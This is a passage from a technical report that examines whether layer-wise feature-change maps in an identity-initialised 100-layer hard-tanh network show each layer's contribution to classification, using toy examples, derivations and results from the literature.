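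Probe accuracy requires a set of images, so the example needs more images and a rule for how each layer changes them. Let class A contain $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and class B contain $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.9)$. Layer 1 multiplies the first feature by 4. Layer 2 takes the absolute value of the first feature, caps it at 1, and adds 0.1 times the result to the second feature. For the image $(1, 1)$, these rules produce the steps $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$.

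At the input, $(0, 1)$ lies halfway between the two images of class A, so no straight line can separate the classes. The best linear rule gets three of the four images right. Stretching the first feature does not help, so the probe's accuracy stays at 75% after layer 1. After layer 2 the class A images have a second feature of 1.1 while the others have 1 and 0.9, and a linear rule gets all four right. The gain is 0 at layer 1 and 25 percentage points at layer 2. (The toy probe is judged on the images it was fitted to, which a real study should avoid.)

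Layer 2 did not add any information about the class. Checking whether the first feature was zero already separated the classes before that layer, but a linear rule cannot make that check. Alain and Bengio generalize this using the data processing inequality, by which no layer can hold more information about the original input than the layer before it. Accuracy rises because the information becomes easier to use.

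Decodability and removal can disagree in both directions. Suppose layer 2 instead added $(0, 0.1)$ to all four images. The probe's accuracy would not improve, since changing its constant cancels any shift common to all images. But the network's accuracy would rise from 50% to 75%, because the shift moves both class A images and one class B image over the network's fixed threshold. A layer can also make a class easier to decode in a coordinate that no later layer uses, and removing that layer would not reduce the network's accuracy. Even an untrained layer can improve probe accuracy. In a convolutional digit classifier with random weights, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through the network.

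### Two layers that do the same work

If the third layer repeats layer 2's step instead of subtracting, the features of the first image end at $(4, 1.2)$ and the score is 1.5. Layers 2 and 3 each add 1.0 to the score. Removing either one leaves a score of 0.5, which is still class A, while removing both gives −0.5, which is class B. Neither layer contributes anything if contribution means that removing the layer changes the class, even though the two layers together decide the class.

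All values in the table were calculated for this report. The accuracies are for the four images, and the other rows are for the image $(1, 1)$.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 2, if layer 3 repeats its step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of feature change | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Additive share | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Path attribution, summed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss of score on removal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
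| Class changes on removal | no | yes | no |
| Loss of accuracy on removal | 0 | 50 points | 0 |
| Gain in probe accuracy | 0 | 25 points | 25 points |

The gain in probe accuracy goes entirely to layer 2 because it comes first. Layer 3 gains nothing, although it performs the same operation.

Redundancy can also hide a layer's effect on the score. If the score stops rising once the second feature reaches 1.1, it is 0.5 with either layer or both, and −0.5 with neither. Removing either layer alone then leaves the score unchanged. A path attribution still distributes a total of 1.0, but the split depends on the path. Switching the layers on one after the other gives 1.0 to whichever comes first, and switching them on gradually together gives 0.5 to each (own calculation).

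Trained image classifiers seem to contain much redundancy. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) replaced the contributions of more and more layers with their averages over the dataset. In models trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been replaced. One large model, MaxViT, lost hardly any accuracy when the last four layers were replaced. The accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on ImageNet, dropped to zero after the last few layers were replaced. The result shows that a small drop in accuracy on removing one layer is poor evidence that the layer does little. It doesn't show how much redundancy a 100-layer plain MLP would have, because the models tested are mostly vision transformers, and skip connections may make such redundancy easier to learn.

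### One decision or a whole dataset

A layer's contribution to one decision differs from its contribution to accuracy, even under the same definition of contribution. Suppose a layer corrects ten images that the network would otherwise misclassify, but causes it to misclassify ten others that it would otherwise get right (own example). The layer changes the outcome for twenty images, yet removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Another layer might add 1.0 to the correct class's score on every image, but if all the scores are far from the threshold, removing that layer also leaves accuracy unchanged.

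Averaging over images also requires a choice about whether to keep the sign of each contribution. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (2017) defines the contribution of a network parameter for one image as the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds of a class when the parameter is present. Under this definition, layer 2 in the two-layer example contributes about 1.44 bits towards class A (own calculation, treating $s$ as the difference between two softmax scores). The paper then averages the absolute values over more than 500 test images, so a parameter that helps half the images and harms the other half by the same amount gets the same value as one that helps them all by that amount.

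Kubota and colleagues draw a separate map for each image, so they need a sense of contribution that applies to a single decision. Neither the gain in probe accuracy nor the loss of accuracy on removal applies to a single decision.

### What feature change could approximate

Path attribution is the closest match to the map of changes. Both give one number per coordinate for one image, and path attribution multiplies the feature change by the average gradient of the score along the path. The map of changes would therefore show the right pattern if the average gradient had about the same size at every pixel, and also the right signs if it had the same sign everywhere. Neither condition follows from starting the weights at the identity. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, note that even a highly active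 unit can lower the score of the predicted class.

The additive share equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta^\ell\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the weights, so the length of the change is informative only together with its direction. With 784 features, a random direction is typically nearly perpendicular to the weights, and a change of length 1 in that direction typically moves the score only about as much as a change of length 0.036 along the weights (own calculation). Ranking layers by the length of their changes works if the changes are all about equally aligned with the weights.

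A quantity can take up much of a network's features without having a larger role in the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer MLPs to report two facts about a list of 32 binary numbers: the value of one entry, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both, and each fact determined exactly one output. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy fact (the value of one entry) accounted for far more of the variation between inputs than the hard one. Variation between inputs is a different quantity from change between layers, but the same caution applies to both.

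Feature change does limit the removal effect. If a layer leaves all the features of an image unchanged, replacing that layer with the identity cannot affect the image's score. More generally, if moving the features by a distance $d$ can never shift the final score by more than $Kd$, the removal effect is at most $K\lVert\delta^\ell\rVert$ (own derivation). A small enough change therefore guarantees a small effect, but the threshold depends on $K$. In the two-layer example, $K$ is 10 for layer 2, and a change of 0.1 was enough to switch the classification from one class to the other. A large change does not guarantee a large effect, since layer 1 made a change thirty times as long and its removal had no effect.

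## The identity-initialised network and the argument for the claim

Path attribution weights each coordinate's change by the average gradient of the score, but the 2021 map omits that gradient. Kubota and colleagues designed a network in which the change alone might still be informative.

### Image and scores side by side

Every layer holds the image coordinates $x^\ell$ and the class scores $z^\ell$. A Fashion-MNIST picture (a small grey image of a piece of clothing) has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, so the network's input has 794 entries, the first ten of them zeros. All layers have this same width, and each weight matrix splits into four blocks:

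$$\begin{pmatrix} z^\ell \\ x^\ell \end{pmatrix} = \phi\!\left(\begin{pmatrix} W_{11}^\ell & W_{12}^\ell \\ W_{21}^\ell & W_{22}^\ell \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z^{\ell-1} \\ x^{\ell-1} \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Multiplied out, this gives one equation for the scores and one for the image:

$$z^\ell = \phi(W_{11}^\ell z^{\ell-1} + W_{12}^\ell x^{\ell-1}), \qquad x^\ell = \phi(W_{21}^\ell z^{\ell-1} + W_{22}^\ell x^{\ell-1}).$$

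The function $\phi$ is hard-tanh. $W_{11}$, a 10 by 10 block, carries the scores forward. $W_{12}$ holds the readout weights, which bring information from the image into the scores. $W_{22}$ turns the old image into the new one, and $W_{21}$ lets the current scores alter the image. This last route is a slight problem for the claim, because a change made through $W_{21}$ is partly a result of the classification so far (own observation), although later layers may still use that change.

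The readout block has 7,840 weights, as many as the single-layer digit classifier described earlier. Each layer therefore contains a small linear classifier that takes the current image as input and adds its output to the running scores.

Before training, every weight matrix is $\sigma I$, with $\sigma$ just above 1. $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ are then smaller identity matrices multiplied by $\sigma$, and the other two blocks are zero. The scores stay at zero through all the layers, so the untrained network gives every class the same probability. The loss depends only on the final scores $z^L$.

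If $W_{11}$ stays near the identity and hard-tanh clips none of the scores, the final scores are approximately a sum over layers (own derivation):

$$z^L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{12}^\ell x^{\ell-1} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{12}^\ell\Bigr)x^0 + \sum_{\ell=2}^{L} W_{12}^\ell\,\Delta^{\ell-1}.$$

The first term on the right is a linear classifier applied to the original pixels. The second contains everything the altered image adds to the decision. The contribution map shows the cumulative change $\Delta^\ell$ without the readout weights that multiply it in this sum.

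### Why a hundred layers can train

Gradients vanish or explode depending on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along its principal directions. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the transpose of the Jacobian, which has the same singular values.

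*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) studies networks in which all of these singular values stay close to 1. This condition, dynamical isometry, means that every error vector roughly keeps its length as it passes back through the network. It is stronger than keeping the average squared singular value at 1, which still allows errors to grow a lot in some directions and vanish in others. Pennington and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with random weights cannot reach dynamical isometry at large depth, but hard-tanh networks can if their weight matrices are random and orthogonal (rotations and reflections) and their inputs are small.

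With identity matrices the calculation is short. An entry that starts at $u$ becomes $\sigma u$, then $\sigma^2 u$, and so on. If it passes 1 or −1, hard-tanh clips it, and since $\sigma$ is greater than 1 it remains clipped in every later layer. The Jacobian is therefore diagonal, with $\sigma^L$ for each entry that escapes clipping and 0 for each entry that does not. For inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $q$, the share of nonzero singular values is

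$$\alpha_L = P\bigl(|u| < \sigma^{-L}\bigr) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{-L}}{\sqrt{2q}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which gives the probability that a Gaussian variable falls within a certain distance of its mean.

Kubota and colleagues chose $L = 100$, $\sigma = 1.0008$ and $q = 0.29$. The nonzero singular values are therefore $1.0008^{100} \approx 1.083$, which is close to 1. They write that about 80% of the singular values lie near 1, but their formula gives about 91% at layer 100 and 94% at layer 1 (recalculated for this report). A share of 80% would need an input variance of about 0.52. The discrepancy matters little to the claim, because most of the signal survives either way. The pixels of real images are not Gaussian-distributed, so the share for a real image also depends on how the experimenter scales it.

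The other singular values are exactly zero, so this is not dynamical isometry in the strict sense. This much clipping would be too much for a network with random orthogonal weights. Pennington and colleagues calculate that such a network needs about $1 - 1/L$ of its units in the unclipped range, which is 99% for 100 layers and requires a variance of about 0.15 (own calculation). It needs this many because random matrices mix the entries, so each layer clips a different part of the signal. If each of 100 layers blocked 6% of the remaining signal, only about 0.2% would get through. In the identity network, the loss does not compound because every layer clips the same entries.

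Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, name this weaker condition and give some evidence for it. The condition requires only that a shared set of directions keep its length through all the layers. Their test networks have 64 units per layer and classify handwritten digits. With 100 ReLU layers and ordinary random weights, the average test accuracy was 10.17%, which is chance level. Using independent random orthogonal matrices gave 11.35%, while using the same random orthogonal matrix in every layer gave 97.19%. In a related design with the absolute value as activation function, preserving a single direction out of 64 was enough for 100 layers to train. The identity is one example of an orthogonal matrix shared by all layers, so these results help explain why the 2021 network trains, and they show that trainability doesn't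 require the identity.

The zeros added for the class scores also help, because the error signal starts in these ten coordinates and zero is as far as possible from the clipping limits. At the start of training, the signal therefore reaches every layer multiplied by a factor between 1 and 1.083, and the clipped pixels do not weaken it (own derivation).

### The argument, step by step

Kubota and colleagues give their reasoning in a few sentences. Spelled out, with two steps that they leave implicit, it goes like this (own reconstruction):

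1. Before training, every layer passes the image on almost unchanged.
2. After training, the weight matrices are still near the identity, so coordinate $i$ of a hidden layer still corresponds to pixel $i$.
3. The difference between a hidden layer's image coordinates and the input therefore consists almost entirely of changes that the network learned.
4. A classifier learns to make its features more discriminative from layer to layer, so the learned changes serve to separate the classes.
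5. The more a coordinate changes, the more it contributes.
6. The difference is therefore a map of the contribution to the classification.

The first step follows from the equations. The second is empirical, and Kubota and colleagues report it as a property of their trained networks. The third and fifth steps are implicit. The third links change across depth to change during training, and the fifth infers the amount of contribution from the amount of change.

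Theory gives some reason to expect each matrix to stay near the identity. In *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, Hayase and Karakida (2020) studied how sensitive a network's output is to its weights. (Hayase is also an author of the 2021 paper.) Under dynamical isometry, each layer's weights have roughly the same influence on the output, and these influences add up, so the total sensitivity grows in proportion to depth. The learning rate must then be inversely proportional to depth, so a 100-layer network can take steps only a tenth as large as a 10-layer network's (own arithmetic). Pennington and colleagues had found the same dependence experimentally in tanh networks. However, Hayase and Karakida analysed random orthogonal weights with a squared-error loss, and their experiments concern the initial phase of training. Enough small steps can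 also move a matrix far from the identity.

A deep network also has less need to move any one matrix. If 100 layers are to double the signal in some direction, each layer only has to multiply it by $2^{1/100} \approx 1.007$ (own calculation). *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* proves a general version for linear residual networks, which have no activation functions. For any target matrix $R$ with positive determinant, and a large enough number of layers $L$, there is an optimal solution in which every layer departs from the identity by at most

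$$\frac{4\pi + 3\gamma}{L}.$$

The departure is measured by its largest singular value, and $\gamma$ is the larger of $|\log \sigma_{\max}(R)|$ and $|\log \sigma_{\min}(R)|$, where $\sigma_{\max}(R)$ and $\sigma_{\min}(R)$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the target $R$. The result also applies to a plain linear network that starts at the identity. Writing each matrix as $I + A$ only shifts the variables by a constant, so gradient descent takes the same path in both forms (own derivation). The theorem shows that a solution near the identity exists, but Hardt and Ma note that it does not guarantee that training stays near the identity.

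### Change across depth is nearly change during training

The best reason to take the claim seriously is how little the untrained network does. Write $\tilde{x}^\ell$ for the image coordinates that layer $\ell$ would produce before training, which are simply $\phi(\sigma^\ell x^0)$. The cumulative change then splits into two parts (own derivation):

$$x^\ell - x^0 = \underbrace{(x^\ell - \tilde{x}^\ell)}_{\text{due to training}} + \underbrace{(\tilde{x}^\ell - x^0)}_{\text{present before training}}.$$

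For a pixel value between −1 and 1, the second part is at most 0.077, even at layer 100. A pixel of 0.5 reaches 0.516 at layer 40 and 0.542 at layer 100. In a randomly initialised network, the untrained part alone is about 1.4 times as long as the image, as calculated earlier, and would hide anything learned. Starting from the identity removes nearly all of the untrained part, so the map shows almost only what training did to the image.

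The small untrained part can distort the map. The scaling adds a faint copy of the image, and pixels outside the range from −1 to 1 have a larger effect. For example, hard-tanh cuts an input of 1.3 down to 1 in the first layer, so the map shows a change of −0.3 that training did not cause. About 6% of entries would lie outside the range if the pixels followed the assumed Gaussian. Both effects disappear if one subtracts $\phi(\sigma^\ell x^0)$ instead of $x^0$ (own suggestion). This does not require running a second network, since the formula gives the untrained features.

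### What the first two updates do

The block equations also show where training begins, and this result supports the claim more strongly than Kubota and colleagues' general remark about discriminative features does. The following derivation is original to this report. It ignores clipping and assumes classes of equal size and full-batch updates.

At the start, all ten probabilities are one tenth. The error signal that reaches layer $\ell$ is nonzero only in the score coordinates, because the readout weights that would carry it back to the image coordinates are still zero. The incoming features are nonzero only in the image coordinates. Each weight's derivative is the product of an error coordinate and an incoming feature, so the first update changes only $W_{12}$, by the same amount in every layer. Row $c$ of each readout block becomes a multiple of $\mu_c - \mu$, the average image of class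 $c$ minus the average of all images. For trousers, the row has positive weights where trousers are brighter than the average garment and negative weights where they are darker.

At the second update, the error signal can reach the image coordinates through the readout weights of all later layers. Layer $\ell$ has $L - \ell$ layers after it. If the first update was small, so that the probabilities are still near one tenth, the learned change that layer $\ell$ now makes to an image $x$ is proportional to

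$$(L-\ell)\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bigl[(\mu_c - \mu)\cdot x\bigr]\,(\mu_c - \mu).$$

The layer adds the class patterns that the image already resembles and subtracts those it resembles least. This moves the image only in directions in which the class averages differ, so the learned changes at this stage are discriminative. The change is largest in the first layer, where it is 99 times as large as in layer 99, and it is absent from layer 100 because no later layer uses that layer's image coordinates.

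The factor $L - \ell$ makes the layers differ from one another at this second update. Identical layers are a known weakness of identity initialisation. Pan and colleagues describe an earlier result that, in linear networks trained with the whole dataset in every batch, the layers stay equal throughout training and the networks have difficulty reaching a target matrix with negative eigenvalues. They show that small, varying batches break this symmetry and that momentum (carrying part of each update over into the next) strengthens the effect. The padded network of 2021 does not need small batches to break the symmetry, since its layers separate even with full batches.

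This argument does not describe the final state of a trained network, which has gone through many thousands of updates, but it does give a prediction that the experiments can contradict. After the first update, the scores at layer $\ell$ are about $\ell$ times the scores at layer 1. The same class therefore has the highest score at every layer, and accuracy in the first layer should already match accuracy in the last.

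### Results on clothing and photographs

Kubota and colleagues trained 100-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The identity-initialised network reached a training accuracy of 1.0 on both datasets. A ReLU network of the same depth with random weights did not learn. The learning curves on their slides run to about 1,500 passes through the data. Test accuracy was much lower than training accuracy, but its values appear only as curves in a figure. The account of the experiments does not give the optimiser, learning rate or number of runs, so the experiments are hard to repeat and it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

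The identity-initialised network differs from the random network in both its initial weights and its activation function. The 100-layer ReLU network with ordinary random weights fails, as Massucco and colleagues' digit experiment would suggest. A tanh or hard-tanh network with random orthogonal weights would be a stronger baseline, since Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer tanh networks of this kind on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that identity initialisation makes a very deep MLP trainable, but gives no reason to think that it works better than other carefully chosen initialisations.

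A network can also reach a training accuracy of 1.0 with learned changes that have nothing to do with what a class looks like. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports networks that fit CIFAR-10 perfectly after every label had been replaced with a random one. Their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing. The large gap between training and test accuracy in the 2021 experiments suggests that some of the learned changes serve to memorise particular training images (own inference). Such changes do contribute to the network's decisions on those images, but a viewer would be wrong to read them on the map as features that distinguish shirts from other classes.

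The slides show the difference between the trained weight matrix and the identity at layers 10, 40 and 100. The differences look small, and Kubota and colleagues conclude that the matrices remain close to the identity. However, they give these differences only as pictures, which cannot show the combined effect of 630,436 small entries.

The paper's example maps, of a shirt and a deer, come from layer 40. The slides follow a shirt through layers 50, 80 and 98, under a heading that says the feature maps emphasise the areas important for classification. At layer 98 the correct class has the highest score. These examples show what the method produces. The shirt remains recognisable, as it should if coordinates still correspond to pixels. But the examples cannot confirm that the emphasised areas mattered for classification, because the faint copy left by the scaling would put a shirt's sleeves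 and collar in the map anyway.

In the score coordinates, every layer holds a running score for each class, so one can measure accuracy at any layer by choosing the class with the highest score and counting how often it is correct. Kubota and colleagues' poster plots this layer-wise accuracy for networks with 100 and 30 layers. Accuracy begins to rise only in the last 30 to 40% of the layers, or from about layer 60 to 70 in the 100-layer network. The poster again gives the exact values only in the figure. Kubota and colleagues take this to mean that some layers extract features while others classify.

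This late rise contradicts the prediction, derived from the first update, that accuracy should be the same at every layer. Training must have moved the network far from its early state, so the discriminative changes derived for that state may not persist.

The division into feature extraction and classification is plausible, but low accuracy at layer 50 has another possible cause. The loss depends only on the final scores, so training does not require the intermediate scores to be right. For example, the score for bags at layer 50 could be 0.5 too high for every image, with later layers subtracting the excess (own example). Layer 50 would then classify nearly every image as a bag, with an accuracy near 10%, even if its scores separated the classes well once the constant was removed. A linear probe, which ignores such a constant shift, could distinguish between these two explanations.

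At layer 40 the running scores have not yet begun to improve, so the changes shown in the example maps must affect the decision mostly through later layers, if they affect it at all. These changes may be useful preparation, but one cannot check this against the scores at the same layer.

### The discriminability index

Kubota and colleagues also compared the changes with the readout weights, using what they call a discriminability index. They add up the readout blocks of all layers up to layer $\ell$,

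$$R^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{12}^k,$$

and compute the correlation between the change in the image coordinates at layer $\ell$ and these summed weights. Each row of $R^\ell$ belongs to one class and has one weight per image coordinate, so the two can be compared entry by entry. A high correlation means that the image has changed most, and in the matching direction, where the readout weights are large. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim, since it brings in the weights that the map itself leaves out.

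A positive correlation would not be surprising, at least early in training. The formula for the second update shows that the first learned changes are combinations of the rows of the readout blocks, so gradient descent produces the correlation. It would still be evidence about how the network works, because a change along a class's readout weights raises that class's score if later layers have similar weights.

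The index is weak on that condition. The scores at layer $k$ depend on the image at layer $k - 1$, so the features at layer $\ell$ can affect the decision only through layers $\ell + 1$ to $L$. The index instead uses the readout weights of layers 1 to $\ell$, which are all applied before the image at layer $\ell$ is computed. There is some justification for including these weights, because the cumulative change builds up gradually and they are applied to its earlier stages. But the map at layer $\ell$ shows the finished change, to which only the later weights are applied.

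It makes no difference early in training, because all layers then have the same readout weights. Once the layers differ, the index can mislead. Suppose that one coordinate has a readout weight of 0.2 for shirts in each of the first 40 layers and −0.2 in each of the remaining 60 (own example). A change of 0.1 in that coordinate at layer 40 agrees in sign with the summed weight of $40 \times 0.2 = 8$, so it raises the index. If the change persists to the end, the later layers add $60 \times (-0.2) \times 0.1 = -1.2$ to the shirt score. The index would then count the change as support for the class even though it lowers the shirt score. Such differences between early and late layers are a practical concern because layer-wise accuracy rises late, so the readout weights of the first 40 layers evidently did not produce scores that classify well.

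Summing from layer $\ell + 1$ to $L$ would fix this (own suggestion). As long as $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ stay near the identity and little clipping occurs, the later sum approximates the gradient of the final scores with respect to the image coordinates at layer $\ell$. Multiplying it by the change, entry by entry, would give an approximate path attribution. A high correlation between the change and the later sum would not provide such an attribution, because correlation is insensitive to scale. It would show that change and influence have similar patterns across the pixels, but a layer with tiny changes could have as high a correlation as one whose changes decide the class.

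## Whether the weights stay close enough to the identity

The 2021 map makes sense only if each hidden coordinate still mostly represents its own pixel. The evidence for this is Kubota and colleagues' pictures of trained weights, in which every entry of the difference between the weight matrix and the identity is far below 1. Small entries don't guarantee that a single layer changes every input only slightly. Even if each layer did, the whole stack of layers between the input and the map might not, and the map needs the whole stack to stay close to the identity.

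### How small entries add up

The matrix $A = W - I$ is the difference between one layer's weights and the identity. Its largest singular value, here called the stretch, is the furthest the layer can move an input before clipping, as a fraction of the input's length. If a layer has 794 units and the entries of $A$ are independent random numbers with a typical size of 0.01, a standard result on random matrices gives a stretch of about $2\sqrt{794} \times 0.01 \approx 0.56$ (own calculation). Such a layer can move some inputs by more than half their length, and it moves a typical one by about 28%.

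These effects compound over many layers because each layer also acts on the changes that earlier layers made. If no layer's stretch exceeds $a$, then $L$ layers can move an input by at most $(1+a)^L - 1$ times its length (own derivation). For 100 layers with a stretch of 0.01 each, this limit is 1.70, compared with 1.0 if the stretches simply added. The limit still holds with hard-tanh for inputs between −1 and 1, because clipping two vectors never moves them further apart.

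Layers approach this limit only if their departures from the identity all push in the same direction. Independent random departures largely cancel, as the next table shows for layers of 794 units. The table gives changes as fractions of the input's length and ignores clipping and the constant $\sigma$ (own calculations).

| Typical entry of $A$ | Stretch of one layer | Typical change by one layer | Typical change by 100 layers | Cosine with the input after 100 layers |
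|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 46 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0028 | 0.028 | 1.00 |

With entries of 0.001, the features after 100 layers still closely resemble the pixels, so subtracting one from the other makes sense, but with entries of 0.01 the features no longer resemble the pixels. Hard-tanh would prevent the 46-fold growth but would not restore the resemblance. Both entry sizes are far below 1 and would look much the same on a colour scale from −1 to 1.

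Kubota and colleagues showed weights only for the Fashion-MNIST network. Their map of a deer comes from the CIFAR-10 network, which is wider. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the layers have 3,082 units, and random entries of 0.01 would give a stretch of 1.11 (own calculation).

Learned departures from the identity are probably stronger than random ones with entries of the same size. The errors in the ten class probabilities sum to zero, so they vary in only nine directions. As long as nothing clips, each full-batch update to a weight matrix therefore has a rank of at most nine (own derivation). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A 794 by 794 matrix of rank nine with a typical entry of 0.01 has a stretch of at least 2.65, almost five times the value for random entries. Training adds up many updates with different directions, so the final rank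 can be much higher, but Zhao and colleagues observed low ranks in networks that start from their scheme of zeros and ones, mostly residual networks. The rank of each matrix grew gradually during training, and they could reduce the final ranks 30% further than in randomly initialised networks without losing accuracy.

The pictures of the shirt are the best evidence that the whole stack stays near the identity. The shirt is still recognisable at layer 98 on Kubota and colleagues' slides, which would be impossible if 98 layers had thoroughly mixed its pixels. But people can recognise a shirt through a lot of noise. Adding a random pattern with half the image's norm would reduce its cosine similarity with the original to 0.89 (own calculation), and most viewers would still see a shirt. One shirt is also weak evidence about the other images or the CIFAR-10 network.

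### Small steps can lead anywhere

*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* provides the usual defence of near-identity layers. It proves that a deep linear residual network with $L$ layers can represent its target while each layer's distance from the identity shrinks in proportion to $1/L$. This supports the contribution map less than it seems to, because the target can be far from the identity even when every layer is close to it.

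Take two pixels with values $a$ and $b$, and let each of 100 layers rotate the pair by 0.9 degrees (own example, with values small enough that nothing clips). The weight matrix of every layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9999 & -0.0157 \\ 0.0157 & 0.9999 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No weight differs from the corresponding entry of the identity by more than 0.016. Yet after 100 layers the pair $(a, b)$ has turned by 90 degrees, so the first coordinate holds $-b$ and the second holds $a$. At layer 40 the first coordinate is $0.81a - 0.59b$, so subtracting $a$ from it would give a number that depends heavily on $b$, a different pixel.

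The theorem even covers any reordering of the pixels that consists of an even number of swaps, since its matrix has a positive determinant. All the singular values are 1, so the bound for 100 layers is $4\pi/100 \approx 0.126$ (own calculation). A stack of 100 layers, each within 0.126 of the identity, can therefore shuffle the image completely. Training has no obvious reason to shuffle pixels, but if it does preserve the match between coordinates and pixels, the small departure of each layer from the identity is not the reason.

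The padded network of 2021 does have a simple solution that leaves the image alone. Suppose a linear classifier with weights $R$ is good enough for the task. Every layer can then have the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} I & R/L \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix},$$

and the product of all $L$ of them adds $Rx^0$ to the class scores (own derivation). With 100 layers, each readout block holds only a hundredth of the classifier. This is the ideal case for keeping weights near the identity, and the contribution map is blank at every layer.

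Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, proved that gradient descent finds a near-identity solution for linear networks that start at the identity, provided the starting loss is small enough. Each layer then stays within a distance proportional to $1/L$ of the identity throughout training, because the loss shrinks fast enough that the updates become negligible before the layers have moved far.

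The constants in the proof allow a starting loss of at most about 0.0007, so the root of the summed squared differences between the target and the identity can be at most 0.037 (own calculation). A target that differs from the identity by 0.01 in fourteen entries is outside the proven range. The proof also assumes a squared-error loss and inputs that vary equally in all directions, but images don't vary this way. Gradient descent may well behave the same way far beyond the proven range, but nobody has shown that it does in a 100-layer classifier.

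Bartlett and colleagues also found targets that gradient descent cannot reach from the identity, even though a near-identity solution exists. One of them reverses the sign of two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Its determinant is positive, so the theorem in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* applies, yet with an even number of layers the loss never falls below a fixed positive value. Neither penalising departures from the identity nor pushing the weights back towards it after every step helps. This result is relevant to any attempt to force the weights of the 2021 network to stay close to the identity, though the proof does not apply directly. It concerns symmetric target matrices, and a matrix that adds $Rx^0$ to the scores is not symmetric (own observation).

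*Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (2018) extends the idea of near-identity layers to nonlinear networks. It covers smooth functions that neither stretch nor squeeze distances by more than a fixed factor. Its building blocks have the form $x + A\sigma(Bx) + b$, with two weight matrices and a skip connection, whereas a layer of the 2021 network has one matrix and no skip connection.

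*Identity Matters in Deep Learning* contains a construction that fits any labelling of the training images with ReLU residual layers. Each layer moves one group of images to positions that encode their classes and leaves the rest in place. With 50,000 images and 100 layers, each group would have 500 images (own arithmetic). Only one layer moves any given image, whereas the 2021 argument assumes gradual change across layers. Hardt and Ma proved their optimisation result only for linear networks and left the extension to nonlinear ones as a conjecture.

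### An approximation that predicts a blank map

Kubota and colleagues use their own version of nearness to justify the discriminability index. They ignore the activation functions, treat $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ as exact identity matrices, and add up the remaining blocks over the layers. Applied to the padded input, in which the class scores are zero, the approximation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} z^\ell \\ x^\ell \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} I & \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{12}^k \\ \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{21}^k & I \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ x^0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{12}^k\bigr)x^0 \\ x^0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

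The lower half is the original image (own derivation). Under this approximation, the feature change is zero at every layer, so the index would correlate the readout weights with zeros. The actual maps are not blank, so what they show comes from terms the approximation omits.

The upper half can be compared with the experiments. If the approximation held up to the last layer, the class scores would be a linear function of the pixels, and the 100-layer network would classify exactly as well as a single layer. The 100-layer network's training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.0. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports an error of 59.70% (40.30% accuracy), apparently on test images, for a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. In *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025), the accuracy of a simple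 neural network, possibly more flexible than a linear classifier, stayed below 50% on the training and test images.

The proper comparison would be the training accuracy of a strictly linear classifier, which neither figure gives. A linear classifier does somewhat better on its training images because it can memorise some of them, but its capacity to memorise is limited. With 3,073 adjustable numbers, a linear rule can usually separate two randomly labelled groups only up to about 6,100 images in total (own calculation from a standard counting result), and any two CIFAR-10 classes have 10,000 training images between them. To classify all of those correctly, a linear rule would also need pixel values that differ systematically between the classes, and the low accuracies suggest that the differences it can use are far too small. The trained CIFAR-10 network is almost certainly not the linear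 function that the approximation describes.

An exact formula shows what the approximation omits. If $h^\ell$ stands for the image coordinates of layer $\ell$ before hard-tanh, the per-layer change is (own derivation)

$$\delta^\ell = \underbrace{(W_{22}^\ell - I)\,x^{\ell-1}}_{\text{pixels altering pixels}} + \underbrace{W_{21}^\ell\, z^{\ell-1}}_{\text{scores altering pixels}} + \underbrace{\phi(h^\ell) - h^\ell}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

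Most of the change probably comes from the deviation of $W_{22}$ from the identity. For random weights of the same size, this deviation has at least about five times the effect of $W_{21}$, because it acts on 784 pixel values, whereas $W_{21}$ acts on ten scores that hard-tanh keeps between −1 and 1 (own calculation for Fashion-MNIST). The gap is larger in the early layers because the scores there are still close to zero.

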